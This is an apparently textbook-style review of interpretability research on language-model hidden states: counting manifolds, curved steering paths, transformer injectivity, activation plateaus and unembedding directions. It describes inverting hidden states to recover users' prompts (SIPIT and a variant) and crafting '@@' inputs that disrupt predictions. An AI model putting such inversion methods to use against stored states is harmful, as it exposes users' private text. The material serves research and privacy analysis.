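When researchers averaged the model's states for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. Only the count changes along the curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variation. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own could suggest that the model keeps the count along one direction.

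Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would work less well than a curve. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on the line, the model would need some very long vectors, which transformers handle badly. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar lengths.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at the positions of earlier line breaks. An attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer's attention part, multiplies the vectors at two positions by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. If both quantities lay on straight lines, this would amount to multiplying two numbers, and the result would keep growing with the count. With curves, the matrices can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks when the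 line of text is nearly full, whatever its width.

A single head is not precise enough. For example, the first head examined gives similar outputs when 5 characters are left and when 17 are left. Other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this plane ranked a position with a line break above one without in 91% of pairs (an AUC of 0.91).

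Interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions from an early layer made the model's predictions considerably worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the part of the state that encodes the count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs that would cause the model to make mistakes. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they also attend to the symbol "@@". Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly symbols from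 code.

It is less clear how general the mechanism is. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same curve in open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

### Moving a state along a curve

If a set of states is curved, the straight line between two of them leaves the set. In the season example, the point halfway between winter and summer is (0, 0, 0.32), which is at the center of the circle and equally far from spring and autumn. A path along the circle passes through either spring or autumn instead.

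Sarfati and colleagues tested how the path taken between hidden states affects the output of Llama 3.2, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution. They then moved final-layer states for an average of 300 towards those for an average of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. Moving the states in a straight line made the output far too spread out at an average of 500, while following the curve kept the standard deviation near 100.

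A wide spread can occur naturally. When the numbers in the prompt switched from an average of 300 to one of 700, the model's own average adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. The straight path fails as a way to change only the average, because it changes the spread too. Sarfati and colleagues also found that a probe trained to tell an average of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby averages, as expected if the relevant direction turns along the curve.

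Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the model's layer 28 states and its output probabilities. They then drew one smooth curve through the average states and another through the average probabilities. The table gives the correlation between distances along the probability curve and two kinds of distance between states.

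| Answers | Distance along the curve of states | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve predicts very well how much the output differs, while straight-line distance predicts it poorly, especially for ages. Moving a state along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday, then Wednesday, the most likely answer on the way. Moving it in a straight line made probability jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes shift to unrelated tokens. Across the four tasks, outputs on the curved path were on average 2.8 times closer than those on the straight path to the outputs the model gives without intervention.

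The researchers also worked backwards, searching for states that would produce a given path of outputs. For weekdays, these states lay much closer to the curve than a straight path did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The fit was weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24).

### What a picture of a circle leaves open

Once interventions have confirmed that a model uses a curve, researchers can predict how the output will change when they move a state and, in Claude's case, which unusual inputs will cause mistakes. A circle in a plot alone supports much weaker conclusions. Word embeddings have a circle of months even though they perform no computation, so finding one in a language model is no evidence that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10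 of 144 questions about months.

In larger models, the circle does affect the answer. Engels and colleagues changed only the position on the circle in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and set the rest of the state to its average. The answer changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole state. A natural guess is that the models add months by moving around the circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B instead finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, to an unrelated addition problem. The sum forms at layer 18, with the help of 28 neurons that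 also add ordinary numbers, but a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which changed the month in the question, because the model could get the starting month from the circle and do the addition elsewhere.

A smooth curve drawn through seven points also gives no information about the space between them. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the weekday circle represents continuous time, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving a state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time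 by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large moves in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

As prompts went from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the states moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. So points between two days do not represent uncertainty about the day.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the experiment of moving states along the circle, using Wurgaft's prompts but starting at layer 2 instead of layer 28. This time the output changed little near each day and switched rapidly between days. They attribute the smooth transitions at layer 28 to its closeness to the output, where changes in the state affect the logits fairly directly. However, weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet run these tests on a continuous concept such as colour.

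## Whether two different prompts can share the same state

Two prompts may lead to the same next word because the network has turned them into the same final hidden state. This seems plausible, since a typical small model reduces a prompt of any length to 4,096 numbers, and several of its parts lose information. For example, normalisation gives almost the same result for a vector and its double, and attention mixes many vectors into one.

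Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, different prompts have different final hidden states if the transformer has smooth components and starts from random weights. This holds before training and after any fixed number of training steps. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The separate parts of a transformer are not injective on all possible vectors, but the theorem covers only the finite set of prompts that fit in the model's context window.

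### The proof

A toy model with one weight, w, shows the idea. Its tokens "red", "green" and "blue" have the embeddings 1, 2 and 4. The state at each position is the token's embedding plus w times the previous state. Two prompts then have these final states:

- "blue red green": 2 + w + 4w²
- "green blue red": 1 + 4w + 2w²

The difference is 1 − 3w + 2w², or (1 − w)(1 − 2w), which is zero only if w is 1 or 0.5. At w = 0.5, both prompts end in the state 3.5. At w = 0.51, they end in 3.5504 and 3.5602. If w is a random number between 0 and 1, the probability that it is exactly 0.5 is zero.

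The proof for real transformers has three steps. The first is to show that the final state for a given prompt is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals a power series. A power series is like a polynomial but may have infinitely many terms. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, as are quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer consists entirely of such operations. Normalisation divides by a measure of the vector's spread, but it first adds a small constant to keep the denominator above zero.

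The second step uses the squared distance between the final states of two prompts, which is also a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the layers, so that the state is the last token's embedding plus its position vector. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head to copy the first token that differs to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give at least one pair the same state still form a set with no volume, and random starting weights avoid it with probability one.

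The third step is to show that training does not push the weights into these sets. In the toy model, it could do so if the loss were ½(w − 0.5)², whose gradient is w − 0.5. One training step of size 1 would then move every w to exactly 0.5, where the two prompts collide. A step of size 0.1 would only shrink the distance to 0.5 by a tenth, so w would never reach 0.5 unless it started there. For transformers and step sizes between 0 and 1, Nikolaou and colleagues show that the weights at which a step flattens the region around them in this way also form a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it cannot squash the region into a set without volume.

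The theorem gives no minimum distance between states. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the toy's w is within 0.00002 of 0.5 for any starting value between 0 and 1, so two different starting values lead to almost the same final state.

### Conditions and exceptions

The proof requires the MLPs to use a smooth activation function. The original transformer's function does not qualify, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not everywhere. This restriction matters little today, since all 18 recent models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use smooth functions.

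Someone can also deliberately build a model in which different prompts share the same state. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other leaves the hidden states unchanged. Giving two positions identical position vectors can have a similar effect if the other weights suppress all other information about position. Standard training from random starting weights produces such identical vectors with probability zero.

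The theorem covers training by plain gradient descent, on any choice of examples. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to the Adam training algorithm. But his proof does not cover clipping, which limits the size of updates, or updates in low-precision arithmetic. Both are common, so for many real models the theorem gives good reason to expect distinct states but does not guarantee them.

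### Rounding on real computers

The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the toy model at w = 0.51, rounding the final states to one decimal place gives 3.6 for both prompts.

In real models, some prompts must share a state because there are more possible prompts than possible states. If Llama 3.1 8B stores its final state as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the state has 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from its vocabulary of 128,256 takes almost 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 3,900 tokens takes more bits than the state has. Nearly all prompts of this length are gibberish. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to show that, at limited precision, prompts of a fixed length can lead to only finitely many outputs.

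On ordinary text, however, nobody has found a collision at normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, web pages and code through the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families and four other models, and compared the states of all five billion pairs of passages. They counted a pair as a collision if every coordinate agreed to about one part in 100,000, and found none. The table gives the smallest Euclidean distances between states for the four other models and for a larger Llama with its weights rounded to four bits.

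| Model | After the first layer | Halfway through | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances grow with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues take to mean that later layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But the vectors also get longer. When von Strauss divided the distances by the vectors' average length, they stayed roughly constant from layer to layer. They also didn't shrink while he trained a small GPT-2, so the toy model's drift towards a collision doesn't seem to be typical.

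Random passages might miss the prompts most likely to collide, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B, and again none collided.

Von Strauss shows that rounding cannot make two states equal if the errors are smaller than half the smallest distance between any two states. He tested this by rounding the states of Llama and Qwen models. He found no collisions at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. His method divides the full range of values in a layer into equal steps, so a few very large values can make the steps too coarse for all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and left the states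 at higher precision.

Normal rounding errors can be fairly large too. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two common 16-bit number formats in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Switching format moved the state after the last layer by 0.93 on average, or about 1% of its length. Distances in different models are not directly comparable, but errors this large could matter for the closest pairs of prompts. Switching format did not change the first generated token in any of 100 tests.

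The most serious counterexamples are long, repetitive prompts. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that the two final states get arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. Roughly, this is because attention takes a weighted average, and one more token among a thousand barely changes an average. In Gemma 7B, strings of about 50 repeated digits brought the difference near the limit of the computer's precision. With varied digits, this took longer strings, and a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a more general result that is not limited to repeated last tokens.

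Both theorems can be true, because two states can differ in exact arithmetic by an amount too small for a computer to store. The tests by Nikolaou and colleagues are consistent with this. The pairs of prompts with the closest states were nearly identical pieces of code, typically differing only in line breaks at the end.

### Recovering the text from the states

If every prompt has its own state, someone who obtains the states may be able to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT, which relies on the state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that point.

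Suppose someone knows the toy model, with w = 0.5, and has the states 4, 3 and 3.5 from a three-word prompt. They try each word in the first position, keep the one that gives the matching state, and then do the same for each remaining position.

| Position | Observed state | State if "red" | State if "green" | State if "blue" | Recovered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | blue |
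| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | red |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | green |

This takes at most nine tests, although there are 27 possible prompts. It works even though w = 0.5 is one of the exceptional weights, because "green blue red" has the same final state, 3.5, but different earlier ones. The final state alone would not be enough to tell the two prompts apart. At almost any other w it would be enough in principle, but finding the prompt could mean trying every combination of words. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering a prompt from its final state alone to future work. SIPIT needs the states at every position, as well as the model's weights.

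For a real model, each test requires running the network up to the layer in question, and there may be 100,000 candidates per position. SIPIT reduces the number of tests by treating the unknown embedding as a continuous vector. It uses gradients to move this vector towards one that would produce the observed state, and first tests the tokens whose embeddings are close to it. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. With versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B whose weights had been rounded to four bits, it recovered all 50 test prompts and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

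Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant that finishes adjusting the vector before it tries any real tokens. They used ten-token prompts and the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. The method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it tried up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position, and 97.5% when it could try up to 10,000 and take twice as many adjustment steps. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions. SIPIT achieved 100% recovery on the same task and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of the new method took about 31 seconds.

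The slower method has the advantage that its errors are easy to detect. After choosing a token, Słowikowski and Majewski run the model on it and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch is about ten billion times larger if any token is wrong, so an attacker can tell whether the recovery succeeded without knowing the original text.

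Some services split a model between a user's device and a server, and send hidden states instead of text. These results show that anyone who has the model's weights can still recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored hidden states should have the same legal protection as prompts.

### Equal outputs from unequal states

Apart from the exceptions above, two prompts that produce the same output always have different final states. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this by adding the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox to 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The next word was always "dog", but the closest two final states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral 7B, 6.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

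Two different prompts also almost surely produce different lists of next-token probabilities. Different states alone don't guarantee this, because softmax gives the same probabilities when all logits shift equally. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that the same proof works here too, because for any two prompts, some choice of unembedding gives them different probabilities. So when two prompts get the same answer, they usually share the most likely token, but their probabilities differ at least slightly.

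The experiments on belief states suggested that the last layer drops distinctions that matter only for later tokens. The theorem implies that, in exact arithmetic, some trace of these distinctions almost surely remains, but it may be too small to affect any prediction or for a probe to find. Knowing that two states differ is therefore not enough to predict the model's behaviour, which depends on how close the states are and whether the rest of the network responds to the difference.

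## Changes inside the network that do and do not reach the output

To test whether the rest of a network responds to a difference between two states, researchers run a model on a prompt, replace the state at the last position after an early layer with a slightly different one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare this run with an undisturbed one, using either the KL divergence between the two sets of output probabilities or the distance between the two states near the end of the network. Each change they test requires running all the later layers again.

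The replacement often has the same length as the original, so that any effect comes from the change of direction. If a is the original state, |a| its length and u a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, then turning the state by an angle α towards u gives

a(α) = cos(α) × a + sin(α) × |a| × u

For example, turning the state (10, 0) by 30 degrees towards (0, 1) gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. In two dimensions a state can only turn left or right, but in thousands of dimensions it can turn in a vast number of directions. Some of these affect the output much more than others.

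### Plateaus around real states

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token passages and turned the state after the first layer in random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau.

Forty degrees is a large change. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that states at the same layer of the same model have a typical length of about 56, and that the states of two random passages are about 40 apart on average. Turning a state of length 56 by 40 degrees moves it by about 38. So a state can move almost as far as the average distance between the states of unrelated passages with little effect on the prediction, as long as the direction is random.

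The plateau is not perfectly flat. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured the distance between final-layer states instead of the KL divergence, it rose slowly at first and then sharply. The later layers shrink the difference without removing it, which is consistent with the theorem that different prompts almost surely keep different states.

The plateau does not surround every point in the space. Both studies also started from artificial states, drawn at random with the same average and correlations between coordinates as real ones, and found weaker plateaus or none. Giglemiani and colleagues built more realistic states by adding up features from a sparse autoencoder. Even when these features matched those of a real state in how common they were and in the angles between them, the plateaus were less pronounced than around real states. The flatness therefore seems to depend on being in the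 region where the model's own states lie, and a plausible mix of features does not fully reproduce it.

### From one prompt's state to another's

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved the state of one prompt in a straight line to the state of another, rather than in a random direction, which usually doesn't lead to any particular state. They took the two prompts' states after the first layer, A and B, replaced A with A + t × (B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final state moved from its original position.

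Janiak and colleagues gradually moved the hidden state after the first layer of the small model Qwen2-0.5B from its value for one prompt to its value for another. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model most often continues with "quiet". The other ended with "in" instead of "very", which makes "a" the likeliest continuation. The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again, and the difference between the logits of "quiet" and "a" followed much the same course. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", however, the output changed gradually all the way. They concluded that the space after the first layer consists of stable regions, within which the output stays similar, separated by sharp boundaries.

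The experiment was repeated with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In untrained networks, the output changed almost evenly along the line. The jumps in the output got steeper as training went on, and they were steeper in larger models. They stopped getting steeper earlier in the smaller of two OLMo models than in the larger one.

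The regions are also large. A state moving between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's MLP switched sign. The network therefore has far more distinct ways of computing than distinct behaviours, which is encouraging for attempts to predict what it will do.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their evidence for this is thin. In the larger sample, the pairs without a sharp jump consistently shared their last token, whatever the passages were about. In one such pair, the passages ended in "And when the" and "how much I am in the". After a single layer, the state at the last position has had little chance to collect information from the rest of the text. The experiment also kept the states at all other positions fixed to those of the first prompt. The regions may therefore reflect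 the latest token more than the meaning of the whole prompt.

### How the layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They recorded the states after each layer and found that the plateaus got flatter and the boundary sharper with every layer the change passed through. The number of layers between the change and the recorded state mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

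Weak effects can add up across layers. As a toy example, suppose x is a state's position on the way from prompt A (0) to prompt B (1), and every layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. Each layer then moves values below 0.5 slightly toward 0 and values above 0.5 slightly toward 1.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
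| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

One layer hardly changes the states. After eight layers, the states that started at 0.30 and 0.45 are nearly the same, while those that started at 0.45 and 0.55 are at opposite ends of the range.

To find out which part of a layer causes the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of either the attention parts or the MLPs at its average over the whole path. Fixing attention made little difference, but fixing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Normalisation does not seem to be necessary, since a version of the model without it had almost identical plateaus. However, that version started out as a normal GPT-2, so its MLPs may have learned to reproduce the effect of normalisation. The MLPs were also most sensitive to small changes in their input exactly at the plateau boundaries.

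*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the layers also pull unusual states back towards normal ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, most layers make a real state slightly longer. Artificial states with the same average and correlations often get shorter instead. A layer can shorten a state only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in high dimensions. After a few more layers, the artificial states grow at nearly the normal rate, so the network seems to have moved them closer to real ones.

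The researchers also drew a circle through two real states, sent it through several layers and measured how much each part stretched. Each state lay in its own basin, a region that the layers stretch little, and a strongly stretched barrier separated the two. Two artificial states usually shared a basin. Barrier height alone ranked a real pair above an artificial one 94% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of artificial state.

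On this view, steering works if it moves a state over a barrier into another basin. When Finlayson and colleagues moved a single state at the start of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals, the model refused to answer. They also tried to make Llama 3.1 continue English text in Chinese. Sizing each change so that the state landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin worked slightly better than using one carefully tuned size for all states. On web text not used for tuning, the most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time with the individually chosen sizes and 74.8% with the fixed size. In this test, the geometry correctly predicted how large a change should be.

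### Concept directions and their mixtures

A popular theory of why networks learn to suppress small changes starts from superposition, the idea that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. Since the concepts' directions are only nearly perpendicular, every active concept slightly activates many others. If the network computes with concepts stored this way, it needs error correction that removes this faint noise and keeps the real signals. The theory predicts that a change in the direction of one concept should reach the output more easily than a change spread over many.

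Later work weakened the first evidence for this prediction. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that moving a state towards another real state affected the output after a smaller move than moving it towards an artificial one. But moving a state towards any target also removes part of the original state. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this by using the difference between two other states as the direction. The gap between real and artificial directions then almost disappeared.

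In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported a stronger test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, using six models from different families with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. They constructed 33 concept directions from matched prompts. For the gender direction, they subtracted the average state for sentences like "She ran home" from the average for sentences like "He ran home". Other concepts included wealth, honesty, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. They rotated the layer 2 state at the last token of five-token prompts and measured how far the state moved in the second-to-last layer.

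An earlier post on the same method, *Finding features in transformers*, reported that the direction from English to Mandarin ends the plateau at a much smaller angle than random directions do. In Qwen3, a turn of about 20 degrees in that direction made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. This alone doesn't confirm the theory, because a network could amplify some directions more than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared pairs of concept directions with mixtures of each pair.

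The result can be drawn as a curve. The horizontal axis shows how far the state moves in the first direction, say wealth, and the vertical axis how far it moves in the second, say gender. Each mixture of the two gets a point where the plateau ends, which the researchers define as the point where the response reaches half of a maximum. (They use the smaller of the two maxima for the pure directions.) Joining these points gives the edge of the plateau. If both axes are scaled so that the plateau ends at 1 for each pure direction, the edge follows the formula

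x^p + y^p = 1

With p = 2 this is a circle, or an ellipse before scaling. A circle looks the same after any rotation, so it doesn't distinguish the two concepts from their mixtures. With a larger p the curve bulges at the diagonals, and it approaches a square as p grows. The network then tolerates larger changes when they mix the two concepts than when they involve only one. For an equal mixture, the formula gives a total distance of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

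| p | Shape of the edge | Distance at which an equal mixture ends the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | circle | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | slightly bulging circle | 1.05 |
| 3 | strongly bulging circle | 1.12 |
| unlimited | square | 1.41 |

In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of concept directions had a median p of 2.30 and a mean of 2.42, while random directions had a mean of 2.03. The strictest control had a mean of 2.05. It used differences between the states of unrelated prompts, which resemble concept directions in everything but meaning. When the researchers gradually rotated concept directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. The mean for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they changed the model, the layer, the measure of the response or the source of the text.

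The effect is consistent but small. With a p of 2.3, an equal mixture of two concepts has to go only about 5% further than a single concept. Noise, however, would usually be spread over many concepts. If the same formula held for a hundred equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, an equal mixture of all of them would have to go about 35% further.

With p = 2, a network can have no more independent sensitive directions than dimensions, so it could not favour each concept in a much larger set over mixtures of those concepts. A higher p removes this limit, which is why Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take their result as evidence of error correction that treats particular directions differently.

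They also suspect that the true p is higher, because their concept directions only approximate the ones the network uses. In a small artificial network whose true directions they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4. Using directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones lowered the measured p to between 2.3 and 2.6. But that network had only two layers and an unusual activation function, so its numbers may not apply to other networks.

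### Other explanations

Plateaus may be unrelated to superposition. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that their results would appear in any model that predicts well and represents concepts as directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention the possibility that real states lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the layers push states that have left this surface back onto it. Finlayson and colleagues' findings on artificial states fit this explanation about as well as they fit error correction for individual concepts.

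The explanations differ on whether the same directions should be special everywhere in the space. The values of p are evidence for special directions, whatever causes the plateaus. However, a high p is not enough to identify a concept. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like concepts.

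The evidence on directions from sparse autoencoders is mixed. *Finding features in transformers* reports that in most cases they ended the plateau no sooner than random directions. In the June study, the most active autoencoder directions had a mean p of 2.28. These results are compatible, because p compares directions only with their own mixtures. Together, though, they make it harder to say whether these autoencoders find the concepts a model uses.

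### Longer prompts

Most of these experiments used prompts of five or ten tokens, while people give language models prompts of hundreds or thousands. Limited evidence suggests that plateaus also exist in longer text. Lee and Heimersheim used passages of 128 tokens, changed the states at all positions at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, and still saw an initial plateau. Finlayson and colleagues took states from random positions in real documents. In some experiments they removed all the preceding text except a start marker, but the pattern of growth in length was similar when they kept the text.

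A long prompt also has many more places to make a change. Changes at earlier positions can reach the output only through attention, which the experiments on the last position hardly test. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ten numbered sentences, added a concept direction to the states of one of them, and asked the model which sentence had changed. The model was right up to 88% of the time when they made the change at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to chance when they made the change beyond layer 8.

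Changes made at early layers in the middle of a prompt can affect the answer. These changes followed concept directions and covered a whole sentence, so the result is consistent with plateaus for small random changes. But it shows that having more layers left can have opposite effects. The extra layers make a plateau flatter at the last position, while at earlier positions they also give attention more opportunities to pass the change on. Hahami and colleagues say late-layer changes fail partly because too few layers are left to use them.

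Some changes reach the output without conveying anything specific. When the researchers asked the model whether it had noticed an added concept, strong early changes made "yes" more likely. But these changes raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no" by almost exactly as much when the researchers asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

### When similar states give similar outputs

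In the early and middle layers, similar states usually give similar outputs, and plateaus can keep the outputs similar even when the change in state is fairly large. But the direction of a change matters as much as its size. Rotating a GPT-2 Small state by 40 degrees in a random direction may have almost no effect, while rotating a Qwen3 state by 20 degrees towards Mandarin changes the language the model writes in. Near a boundary, a much smaller change can alter the output.

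Predicting the output from an early state therefore requires knowing which region the state is in and how far away the boundary is in the relevant direction. So far, researchers find the boundaries by running later layers on many altered states, which takes more computation than running the original prompt. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that it may be possible to predict the boundaries from the MLPs' neurons, by calculating which of them have to switch on or off to make the layer most sensitive, but they have not yet tried this.

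The rule also changes with depth. Each layer adds a little to the plateau, which would explain why the weekday experiments produced sudden switches only when the change was made in an early layer. After the last layer, no MLPs are left to absorb a change.

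## Small changes to the final state that reverse the prediction

Even after the last layer, the size of a change to the hidden state poorly predicts its effect on the model's choice of next word. In the toy model, the state (2, 0.9) gives "cup" a logit of 2 and "glass" a logit of 1.98. Moving the state to (2, 1.1) raises "glass" to 2.02, which makes it the most likely next word. Moving ten times as far from (2, 0.9), to (4, 0.9), leaves "cup" the most likely.

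The gap between the two logits is 0.1 times the first coordinate minus 0.2 times the second. The logits are equal along the line where the second coordinate is half the first, and the original state is only 0.09 away from that line. The short move reverses the prediction because it crosses the line, while the long move leaves the prediction unchanged because it leads away from the line.

### Two measures of a change

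In a real model, singular directions show which changes to the state have a large effect on the logits. Among all changes of length 1, one along the first singular direction shifts the logits furthest, and the size of that shift is the first singular value. The second singular direction shifts the logits furthest among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Computing these directions requires only the weights.

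Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction, so we can leave out any such shift. The toy model's two singular directions then lie within 3 degrees of the horizontal and vertical axes, with singular values of 1.60 and 0.14. The choice between "cup" and "glass" therefore depends heavily on the direction that the unembedding amplifies least.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested whether real models are similar. The study uses two measures of a change to the final state. The logit distance counts all tokens equally:

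logit distance = sum over all tokens of (change in the token's logit − average change)²

The prediction change is KL(p, p′), the KL divergence from the old probabilities p to the new ones p′.

The table compares two moves of length 0.2 in the toy model.

| New state | Changes in the logits of cup, glass, car | Logit distance | Prediction change | Most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0.9) | 0.2, 0.18, −0.2 | 0.102 | 0.00066 | cup |
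| (2, 1.1) | 0, 0.04, 0 | 0.0011 | 0.00020 | glass |

The second move has a logit distance 95 times smaller than the first, but its prediction change is only about three times smaller. To see why the measures disagree, we can write both as sums over pairs of tokens. If V is the size of the vocabulary, d1 and d2 are the changes in two tokens' logits, and p1 and p2 are their probabilities, then

logit distance = (1/V) × sum over all pairs of (d1 − d2)²

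prediction change ≈ ½ × sum over all pairs of p1 × p2 × (d1 − d2)²

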